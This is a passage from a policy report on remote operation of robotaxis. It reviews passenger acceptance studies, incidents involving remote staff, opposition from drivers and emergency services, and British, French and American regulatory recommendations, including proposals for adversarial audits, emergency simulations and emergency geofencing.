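The Norwegian study is larger and concerns road vehicles. Its researchers showed 1,902 people pictures and short descriptions of a future self-driving minibus, randomly telling some that it would have a steward on board and others that it would be fully autonomous. The pictures also varied in seating and in the ethnicity of the other passengers. The steward made no significant difference to acceptance, even among anxious people, whom the researchers had expected to prefer one.

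The researchers recruited about twice as many people as they had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect, so a large effect is unlikely. But they accept that their pictures may not have been vivid enough to influence anyone. A steward matters more to someone alone in a minibus at night with a shouting stranger than to someone answering questions at home.

*Experiencing Urban Air Mobility* (2023) came closer to a real journey by putting people in a simulated air taxi, with or without a crew member. Participants felt good overall, and the crew member's presence had no clear effect on this. The researchers thought that staff on board might matter most when something goes wrong. If so, experiments in which every journey goes smoothly will underestimate the value of having a person available to step in.

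Pan, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *A priori acceptance of automated rideshare services*, compared people's reasons for using automated taxis that have a safety operator on board with their reasons for using ones that have a remote operator. They surveyed 580 people (average age 32) online about their attitudes and intentions. People who trusted the safety operators saw less risk, and those who saw less risk were more inclined to use the service.

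Respondents who thought ride-hailing with human drivers was risky were more inclined to use a service with a remote operator, but no more inclined to use one with an operator in the car. Some passengers may therefore like remote operation partly because there is no stranger in the front seat. These correlations do not show how many more people would ride if a company added a remote operator.

None of these experiments tested the differences in remote operation that matter most to a robotaxi passenger. A remote operator may give the car guidance without speaking to passengers, may answer a passenger who presses a button, or may be able to drive the car. A good experiment would randomly assign real passengers to one of these arrangements, include a journey on which the car gets stuck, and record who books again.

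### What staff on board do for passengers

Research on automated shuttles gives a better idea of what a remote operator would have to replace. *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses* (2022) describes two German pilot projects, in Kelheim and Kronach, where the law required an operator on board. The researchers rode with operators for 12 hours and interviewed 40 members of the public, 25 of whom had just taken a ride.

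The operators waved other drivers past, cleaned sensors, explained sudden stops and told people to fasten their seat belts. They also calmed nervous passengers. One would ask newcomers whether it was their first time on the autonomous bus and, if they said yes, reply "me too". On the American shuttle that Carriero and colleagues studied, the operator spent more time talking to riders than on anything else.

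A remote operator with a microphone could do some of this. The German researchers asked another 40 people, in an online questionnaire, about shuttles without an operator on board. They were almost evenly divided on whether having an operator was important, but 68 per cent would ride without one and 24 per cent would not. The researchers offered four substitutes: a human assistant on a screen, a hologram, a robot and a chatbot. People liked the human and the hologram best. Some preferred the human because a real person could react in an emergency, although none of the four had any role in driving. A company that shows passengers a human assistant on a screen may therefore lead them to expect more help than the assistant can give.

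The German sample was small and young, with a median age of 24, so the 68 per cent is a poor guide to what the public would do. Earlier results from staffed shuttles are limited because riders might have answered differently if they had been alone. The US Department of Transportation's *Almost 90 percent of automated shuttle bus riders* (2019) reports that, of 119 people who took an accompanied ride in Berlin, nearly 90 per cent were at most slightly worried about their safety.

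### When people discover the remote staff

Human help can also make people doubt the technology. Passengers on the German shuttles wondered why an "autonomous" bus had a man in it, and some questioned whether it was automated. They had reason to doubt it, because the operators drove manually about half the time.

Passengers cannot see a remote operator, so they may not doubt that the car drives itself until they read about the staff in the news. The Senate hearing in February 2026 raised this doubt for some commentators, who took Waymo's staff in the Philippines as proof that the cars did not really drive themselves.

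It is unclear whether the hearing reduced trust among the wider public. The second wave of Batur and Pendyala's survey began that month, and it may be possible to compare it with the first if both asked the same questions.

None of the experiments above compared passengers who had been told about remote help with passengers who had not. Still, learning about the help by surprise probably harms public acceptance more than the help itself does. A company that explains the role of its remote staff before a passenger's first ride has less to fear from a news story about them. A full explanation would include how often the staff step in, but companies have been unwilling to disclose this.

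### Passengers with nobody beside them

Passengers have worries unrelated to how well the car drives. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) drew on 18 interviews about real rides. Low cost, curiosity and recommendations had attracted people, and they liked the consistent driving and feeling in charge. They were less happy about how little the service explained and how it would handle an emergency. Privacy also affected their experience.

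Remote staff can help in an emergency only by talking, watching and calling someone. In Los Angeles, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on the way home from a party. Carlson and Lung (2026) report in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* that a remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip ended.

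A remote assistant cannot shake a sleeping passenger awake as a taxi driver can, and company rules often require a 911 call if the passenger does not respond. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Emergency crews have to treat each one as potentially life-threatening.

The assistant is right to call, because an unconscious passenger may be dying. But this passes part of the taxi driver's job to a public ambulance service. The company could send its own staff first, though a passenger who really was ill would then wait longer for treatment.

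The cameras that let a remote assistant check on a sleeping passenger also let the company watch everyone else. In July, Neuman (2026) reported in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that Waymo had disabled a car and alerted police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from it. Many people would want a company to act in that case, but it is harder to decide what else staff may look at and when they may report it. Remote staff add to the privacy concern, since a passenger may mind being watched by a stranger more than by a computer.

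### Fewer crashes and easier journeys

Supporters' main argument is safety. Andrew Miller, a transport writer who defended Waymo's remote staff, pointed out at an event described by Harvard Law School that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Waymo's data indicate that its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026).

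Maxwell was summarising a CNN investigation that also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services, neither of which a crash rate measures. A city can reasonably believe that robotaxis injure fewer people and still object to them blocking streets.

Driverless cars could also help people who cannot drive. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and partially sighted people said that they already trust strangers with their lives every day. One said of ride-hailing that "if we can't see the driver, it might as well be driverless". Passengers with guide dogs would also avoid the problem that some human drivers object to the dogs.

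When a driverless car brakes sharply for no clear reason, passengers may blame the whole technology rather than a single driver. A remote operator could explain what happened, which would especially help passengers who cannot see the road, but could not fold a wheelchair or walk someone to the door. Respondents to the Law Commission wanted more evidence on whether remote driving is safe for disabled and older road users, who share the street with these vehicles even if they never ride in one.

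### Drivers and emergency crews

The most organised opposition comes from professional drivers. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta told the city council that its members had been getting lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo arrived. The union wants to stop robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport and to fund retraining with a fee of $0.50 to $1 on each robotaxi ride.

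The union admitted that it had no hard data, only complaints and screenshots of earnings. Its claim is plausible, because Uber offers Waymo's cars in Atlanta through the same app that sends work to Uber's drivers. Comparing the change in drivers' earnings after robotaxis arrived with the change over the same period in a similar city without them would test the claim. The fee would not raise much at first. Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta in 14 months, so if an average ride were five miles, the fund would have received about $0.5 million to $1.1 million.

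Many Americans share the drivers' concern. In the 2021 data that UC San Diego's researchers used, about 85 per cent expected ride-hailing and delivery drivers to lose their jobs because of driverless cars. Remote operation strengthens this objection because it helps companies do without a driver in each car. It creates some jobs, some of them abroad, but far fewer than it helps to replace.

Emergency services object mainly to cars that get in their way, as happened during San Francisco's power cut and in the incidents that led Texas to tighten its rules. Remote staff can address this complaint by answering fire crews at once and getting the car moving, but they make it worse if they leave crews on hold. The calls about sleeping passengers are a separate burden that answering faster would not reduce.

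### Boston's safety driver

These objections combined in Boston. Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School told the Harvard event that taxi and ride-hailing drivers had packed a hearing on a Massachusetts bill supporting driverless cars. They then lobbied the city council and began collecting signatures for a ballot initiative that would require a safety driver in every automated vehicle at all times. Fagan said the requirement would effectively "kill the industry" in Boston.

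If a rule required a person on board every automated car, that person could wake a sleeping passenger, help with a wheelchair and move the car for a fire engine, even with no mobile signal. The rule would also preserve driving jobs. But a company that had to pay someone to sit in every car would lose most of its reason to automate the driving, and passengers who prefer to ride without a stranger could no longer do so. The rule is less certain to improve safety, since the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had a safety driver.

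A remote safety driver would not satisfy a rule that requires someone in the vehicle. If the initiative allowed one remote driver per car, a human would still watch the road, but that person could not physically help a passenger and might work outside Massachusetts.

Miller saw the opposition as an attempt by competitors to use regulation against a newcomer, and urged policymakers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks for ordinary consumers. Fagan replied that regulators serve their constituents, who may reasonably want different things in Arizona and California. The national survey partly supports Fagan, since three in four Americans want communities to have a say. It does not show how many would still want a safety driver if requiring one meant having no robotaxis.

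## Recommendations for preparing a country

*Preparing a nation for autonomous vehicles* (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2015) estimated what the United States could gain from automated vehicles, listed the barriers to adoption and made recommendations to the federal government. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 700,000 miles in California, and no company ran a driverless taxi service.

### The benefits expected in 2015

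Fagnant and Kockelman counted savings from fewer crashes, less congestion and cheaper parking. Human error was the main cause of more than 90 per cent of crashes, and over 40 per cent of fatal ones involved alcohol, drugs, distraction or tiredness. They therefore assumed that early automated cars would crash half as often as ordinary ones, and that later models would crash even less often.

| Automated vehicles' assumed market share | Assumed fall in crashes per vehicle | Lives saved a year | Yearly economic benefit | Yearly benefit including pain and loss of life |
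|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1,100 | $25.5 billion | $37.7 billion |
| 50% | 75% | 9,600 | $102.2 billion | $211.5 billion |
| 90% | 90% | 21,700 | $201.4 billion | $447.1 billion |

Crash savings make up nearly 80 per cent of the largest figure, so it depends on an assumed 90 per cent fall in crashes that nobody had measured. Fagnant and Kockelman called the analysis "inherently imprecise" and meant it to give only an order of magnitude.

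They also left out some costs, including the jobs that many of the 240,000 taxi drivers and 1.6 million lorry drivers might lose. They didn't allow for remote staff either. In their calculations, the average American car drives 10,600 miles a year at 30 mph, which takes about 353 hours. With Waymo's February 2026 staffing, remote assistance would cost 58 cents an hour, or about $200 a year for such a car. That is a tenth of the $2,000 economic benefit they expected from each early automated car, so including it would reduce the benefit but not eliminate it.

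Another assumption, that shared automated cars would drive little of their distance empty, now looks less realistic. The share was 8.7 per cent in a simulation of Austin, but it has recently been nearly half for Waymo's cars in California.

### Six barriers and three recommendations

Fagnant and Kockelman listed these barriers:

- **Cost.** The equipment added more than $100,000 to the price of most automated vehicles.
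- **Certification.** States were writing their own rules. Nevada, for example, wanted evidence of at least 10,000 miles of automated driving.
- **Liability and public perception.** If a car swerved to avoid a deer and hit something else, a court might judge its software more harshly than a startled human.
- **Security.** A virus might spread quietly for a week, then make every car accelerate to 70 mph and veer left.
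- **Privacy.** Nobody had settled who owned a car's travel data or who could see it.
- **Missing research.** Planners lacked credible estimates of how many automated vehicles to expect by a given date.

They recommended that the federal government pay for more research, especially on how the vehicles would affect the wider transport system. They also wanted national guidelines for certifying vehicles, modelled on the federal manual of road signs and signals, which states adopt with a limited number of local changes. Finally, they recommended standards on liability, security and data privacy, with federal rules on what data companies could share and with whom.

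### What the United States did with the advice

The federal government has funded some of the research. In 2019, for instance, the Department of Transportation awarded about $60 million to eight projects demonstrating automated driving.

The United States has only partly followed Fagnant and Kockelman's advice on certification. NHTSA published a model policy for states in 2016, then replaced it with shorter voluntary guidance a year later. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle departments, published its own shared advice, now in its fourth edition, *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024). This is close to the common document that Fagnant and Kockelman wanted, but states do not have to follow it.

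The government has done least about the third recommendation. State law still mostly governs liability, and NHTSA's advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. In December 2015 Congress made the data in a crash recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. That protects people who drive their own cars, but a company usually owns a robotaxi, so the law doesn't protect the passengers or the people the vehicle hits.

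Fagnant and Kockelman did not foresee remote operation. They wrote that safety would depend on how often a human had to take control, but they meant someone in the car. Their certification guidelines would have covered the vehicle but not the control centre.

Others considered remote operation later but did little about it. Goodall found that a 2017 draft of the Uniform Law Commission's model legislation defined a "remote driver", but the final 2019 version dropped the definition. A sensible early plan for automated vehicles can still overlook the people who help operate them remotely.

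### Project Endeavour in Britain

Britain commissioned advice specifically on remote operation. As part of Project Endeavour, a government-backed programme to speed up the introduction of automated vehicle services, researchers at the transport consultancy TRL studied how to move the people in a test vehicle to a remote post. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) knew of no British trial that had run on public roads without a safety driver on board.

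The study drew on a systematic literature search and 17 interviews. About six interviews were with developers and ten with manufacturers, trainers, fleet managers and researchers. Only one was with someone from the group comprising regulators, other public bodies and insurers. The evidence is therefore better on what developers needed than on what an insurer would accept or a regulator could enforce.

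Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found gaps in the law, in technical standards and in knowledge:

- Traffic laws from the 1980s did not anticipate a driver outside the vehicle.
- The government's code of practice required remote operators to have the same oversight as a safety driver on board, but did not explain how a company could prove this.
- Companies used the same terms for different activities, and nobody certified remote workstations.
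- Developers were reluctant to share what they learned from trials, for commercial reasons.
- Nobody had established suitable working hours for remote operators.

Most of the recommendations were for the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit that had helped commission the work. Many were to review, discuss or support something, which is easy to agree to but hard to check afterwards. One was to promote safety review tools that TRL had developed. The tools may well be useful, but TRL had an interest in recommending them.

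### Who would do what

A British test vehicle typically carried a safety driver and a test assistant, who watched the system's data and warned the driver of problems. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues divided remote work differently. One role assisted vehicles and passengers. The other, "remote control", covered both driving a vehicle from a distance and watching it continuously with an emergency stop within reach.

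| Requirement or duty | Remote assistance | Remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence for the type of vehicle | Yes, with possible exceptions | Yes |
| Licence held for a minimum period, and above-average driving skill | No | Yes |
| Training in hazardous situations and when to intervene | No | Yes |
| Training in how to stop the vehicle in an emergency | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to stop the vehicle in an emergency | No | Yes |
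| Duty to pay attention to the surroundings and traffic laws | Yes | Yes |
| Recording data and fixing minor software faults | Yes | No |
| Some liability for failing to take control when asked | No | Yes |

These requirements suit remote drivers, who steer the vehicle, better than remote assistants, who respond to its requests for help. Assistants would have to obey traffic laws but would get no training in hazardous situations, because Kalaiyarasan and colleagues thought that assistants' work should not be critical to safety. The agent in the Austin school bus case needed that training. Assistants would also learn how to make an emergency stop but would have no duty to make one, so an assistant who saw a child in front of a moving car would not know whether to act.

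Kalaiyarasan and colleagues also suggested a special licence for each use of remote operation. This would let the government require more of someone who drives lorries remotely than of someone who talks to passengers. But if the uses changed every year, the licences would have to change too.

### The order of steps

The roadmap at the end of the Project Endeavour reports covers eleven workstreams under three themes. The industry, users and society theme includes legislation and insurance, licensing, public acceptance and training. The vehicle and technology theme covers cybersecurity, data, workstation design, network connections and testing. The infrastructure theme covers data sharing and communications. Each milestone would take at least a year, and Kalaiyarasan and colleagues warned that their dates were only estimates.

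*Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles: Liability, Regulation and Public Acceptance* recommends that companies move the test assistant out of the vehicle before the safety driver. This order is less risky because the assistant already works mostly from screens and the safety driver can still brake. The paper also recommends that in early trials without a safety driver, someone should stay within sight of the vehicle, able to stop it or take over. Operators should train on the actual remote equipment before using it in public, and the company should have to show that the vehicle can stop safely if the network fails.

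This order lets a company test whether its remote staff understand what they see, while someone nearby can still correct a mistake. Beijing used a similar progression in its test zone. Britain has not made these steps compulsory. In December 2025 the government was still asking for evidence on remote operators' training and hours, more than four years after TRL raised both issues. The industry's definitions also still conflicted in June 2026, when Shi and colleagues were trying to reconcile them.

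### Testing the control centre

By 2026, regulators had real failures to learn from. *Backroom Drivers*, a forthcoming essay by Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law in New York, responds to the risks of remote staff (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*). Wansley considers their work critical to safety even when they only advise, and names four ways it can go wrong: a slow or broken connection, a surge of requests, a misunderstood scene, and fatigue.

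Wansley wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks before they cause harm, while leaving companies free to choose how to manage them. Wansley proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing. The details below are one way to put these tools into practice.

### Adversarial audits

An adversarial audit, in which examiners try to make the operation fail, is the best of the three tools for finding staff who misread a scene or make mistakes when tired. It goes further than TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's training programme. A company with good written procedures can still employ people who answer "No" when the picture shows a school bus with its signals on.

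Auditors could put recorded or simulated scenes into the ordinary queue, so that agents would not know which requests were tests. No real car would act on the answers. The scenes could require the judgements that Koopman lists, such as whose turn it is to cross a one-lane bridge. The auditors could also delay the video, drop part of it, or send the hardest questions near the end of a night shift.

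The number of questions matters. Suppose agents give a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 requests. The chance that they answer *n* independent questions without such a mistake is:

*0.999ⁿ*

If one in 1,000 answers were dangerous, an audit of 3,000 questions would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the true rate was below one in 1,000. At a minute each, the questions would take 50 hours of agents' time, which costs $1,250 at $25 an hour. Building realistic scenes and paying the auditors would cost far more.

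Even one dangerous answer in 1,000 may be too many. If each of the 1,760 or so daily stops that Hubbard counted in California involved one question, Waymo could pass this audit and still send its cars nearly two dangerous answers a day. The car's own checks would presumably catch some of them, so auditors should also test how the car's software responds to a wrong answer.

The company should pay for the audit through its permit fee, but the regulator should choose the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on it. The audit would also fail if agents learned to recognise the test scenes, or if the company sent the scenes to its best agents. Assigning scenes at random and using new footage would make both harder.

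### Emergency simulations

A simulation tests the whole operation with many cars needing help at once. An audit of individual answers would not have predicted the backlog during San Francisco's power cut, when the agents may have answered each question correctly but too late. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) makes the broader argument that a good record on ordinary roads does not show how robotaxis will behave in exceptional situations.

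A regulator could replay the requests from the December 2025 power cut, scaled up to the company's current fleet. The company would answer the requests with the staff it would normally have at that hour, while a separate team handled the cars on the road. The regulator would record the longest wait, the share of wrong answers and how soon the company decided to stop taking passengers. Police and fire dispatchers could call the company's hotline during the exercise, since callers waited on hold during the real power cut.

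The company would pay for its staff and the simulation. It should also cover the city's costs, because the exercise is meant to protect the city from the company's cars. A large operator could afford several exercises a year. A firm with seven agents on duty would find it expensive to bring in a second team for even one afternoon. The regulator might therefore let small firms test at night or with their fleets parked.

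A company can most easily defeat a simulation if it knows the date, because it can bring in all its staff that day. The regulator could instead announce a period of several weeks and start the simulation within it without further notice. A failing mobile network is harder to imitate, because a simulation run inside a control centre tests the people and the software but not the signal on the street. Some tests should therefore use a few real cars in a closed area with their connections cut.

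### Emergency geofencing

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a vehicle's software treats as a limit. Emergency geofencing would keep automated vehicles out of an area affected by an emergency such as a fire or a flood. Fewer vehicles would then need help, so geofencing can protect emergency crews even if the control centre has too few staff.

*Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (Wansley, 2024) proposed an earlier, slower version of the idea, in which a recall would restrict where an unreasonably dangerous system could drive until the developer produced safer code. California's November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving worked in much the same way, though a state imposed it.

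An emergency needs a faster process. A fire commander could draw the closed area on a map, and the city's system would send it to every company at once. Cars outside the area would route around it, and cars inside would leave or park out of the way. California already requires part of this under its two-minute rule for closed areas.

The software would be fairly cheap for a company to add to cars that already follow a map. The city would need a secure system and trained staff, which a levy on the fleets could fund. While an area was closed, companies would lose fares and passengers would lose rides. These losses could become large if officials closed areas whenever robotaxis were a nuisance, so each closure order should end automatically unless someone renews it.

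The weak point is the connection, because a car that has lost its signal cannot receive the new boundary, and the event that prompted the order may also have cut the signal. Companies would need to decide beforehand what an unreachable car does. It could block a street if it stops at once, or enter the closed area if it carries on. Pulling over at the first suitable place seems the best default, if the car can find one without help.

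Someone could also empty a district of robotaxis by sending a false order, which is a good reason to verify the sender. In a wildfire, a rule that kept every car out could strand people who had no other way to leave. Officials should be able to choose a route and let vehicles in along it to collect passengers.

### Rules before deployment or after harm

The legal scholar Amin Yacoub argues that Congress should give NHTSA clear authority to regulate automated driving technology. The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which summarises his argument, notes that no federal regulator reviews the technology before it reaches the road. France requires something close to such a review, and under DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a methodological document from the French transport ministry, the safety demonstration must cover remote intervention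 if the system relies on it to operate safely.

Regulators should act before a failure harms the public, mainly because one control centre serves a whole fleet. A bad procedure or a failed connection can therefore affect hundreds of cars in the same hour.

Regulators who write rules too early may write the wrong ones. Fodouop (2023) proposes in *The Road to Optimal Safety* that NHTSA revise its standards after each crash, using the industry's own data and simulations. A regulator could replay the crash to see whether a proposed rule would have helped. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued for a permissive approach because delaying the vehicles also delays any reduction in deaths they bring.

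Fagnant and Kockelman expected 12 million automated vehicles to save 1,100 lives a year. In proportion, a fleet of 4,500 would save 0.4 lives a year, or about four if each robotaxi drove ten times as far as a private car. A review that delayed a fleet of this size by a few months would directly lead to few additional deaths, although it might also slow the growth of later fleets. As fleets grow, the argument for avoiding delay gets stronger, but one failed control centre can also do more damage.

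Another limit of learning from crashes is that the most useful evidence on remote staff may not involve one. Nobody was hurt, for example, when the Waymo passed the school bus in Austin. Countries that prefer to wait for evidence should therefore record wrong answers from remote staff and long waits for their help, as well as collisions.

A country has to enforce whichever approach it chooses. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that Zoox's federal exemption came with a promise that regulations would evolve with the company's technology. Bode (2026) reports that by September, NHTSA was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab robotaxi on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process. If a company can skip the review and keep operating, competitors that go through it are at a disadvantage.

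### Fixed limits or company safety plans

Fixed limits are most useful to a country with few specialists, because they are easy to enforce and leave even a company with good lawyers little to dispute.

A safety plan can be tailored to the work, as the Law Commission wanted for its licences. Australia has moved in this direction. Its National Transport Commission earlier proposed a power to make prescriptive rules for remote driving, but the commission's *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024) proposed more targeted measures.

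Companies tend to write plans that describe what they already do. AVSC (2023), a best practice for remote assistance published by the industry's consortium, sets out the situations that should trigger a request for help. This is useful, but regulators need a way to check whether a company follows it. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, argued in a submission quoted by Collision Repair Mag that safety cases "should not rely solely on manufacturer assertions" and called for independent checks.

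Wansley's audits and simulations would provide such checks without prescribing the method. Fixed limits still make sense where the physics is well understood, as with a car's speed during a delay in remote driving. For remote assistance, a tested plan is better, but a country that can't afford the tests would be safer with a crude limit than with an unchecked plan.

### National or local authority

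The best argument for national rules is Fagnant and Kockelman's comparison with the road sign manual. A stop sign means the same thing in every state, so drivers and manufacturers need to learn it only once. A single set of terms would help remote staff in the same way.

Local fire chiefs and city officials know things that a national regulator cannot, such as which street is closed or when a festival will fill the roads around a park. A national office could not draw an emergency geofence in time to be useful.

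Certification of remote staff could follow the model of driving licences. Fagnant and Kockelman note that all but five states belonged to a compact under which they recognise one another's licences, and a driver who crosses a state line must still obey local traffic law. States could recognise a common certificate for remote staff and add a short test on their own rules, such as when to stop for a school bus.

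### Confidential or public reporting

People are more likely to report their own mistakes if the reports will not reach the press or prosecutors. American aviation has relied on such confidentiality since 1976, when NASA began collecting reports from pilots and controllers. A remote agent who nearly sent a car through a red light may be the only person who knows why. Confidential reporting may also help with the commercial secrecy that Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found. They suggested workshops where companies could share results, but competitors have little reason to describe their failures to one another in person.

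Public reporting lets people outside the regulator check its work. Cities, insurers and researchers could see whether one fleet needed far more help than another, and voters could judge whether officials had responded. For this reason, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey demanded that companies disclose how often remote staff intervene. Consumer Reports asked more narrowly that crash reports include whether the vehicle had requested human help.

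A country can keep an agent's account of a mistake confidential while the company publishes the number of mistakes and the regulator publishes the results of audits and drills. The victim of a crash should still have access to its factual record. This is harder for small fleets, where a published count of one mistake may identify the agent, so the regulator might combine the counts from several months or several companies.

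### Where the recommendations stand

The table includes two proposals by the Law Commission for comparison.

| Recommendation | Proposer | Problem addressed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More federal research on automated vehicles | Fagnant and Kockelman | Little knowledge of their effects on transport | Partly carried out |
| National guidelines for state certification | Fagnant and Kockelman | Conflicting state requirements | Voluntary guidance only |
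| Federal standards for liability, security and privacy | Fagnant and Kockelman | Legal uncertainty and misuse of data | Mostly not carried out |
| Common terms for remote operation | Kalaiyarasan and colleagues | Companies using one word for different jobs | Several definitions still in use |
| Special licences, training and working hours for remote operators | Kalaiyarasan and colleagues | Unqualified or tired staff | British government gathering evidence; no rules yet |
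| Someone on board or within sight in early trials | Kalaiyarasan and colleagues | Failure of untested remote systems | Not compulsory in Britain |
| A licence for companies that only drive vehicles remotely | Law Commission | No official check on their operations | Not adopted |
| Insurer pays first after a remote driving crash | Law Commission | Victims having to find out who was at fault | Not adopted |
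| Remote intervention included in the safety demonstration | DGITM | Approval of a vehicle without its control centre | Part of French guidance since January 2024 |
| Adversarial audits | Wansley | Wrong answers, fatigue and poor connections | Proposal; existing audits check company procedures |
| Emergency simulations | Wansley | Surges in requests for help | Proposal; San Francisco's mayor has asked for proof of readiness |
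| Emergency geofencing | Wansley | Vehicles entering or blocking emergency areas | Proposal; California has a similar two-minute rule |
| Public figures on how often remote staff intervene | Office of Senator Edward J. Markey | Claims of autonomy that nobody can check | No federal duty; all seven companies refused |
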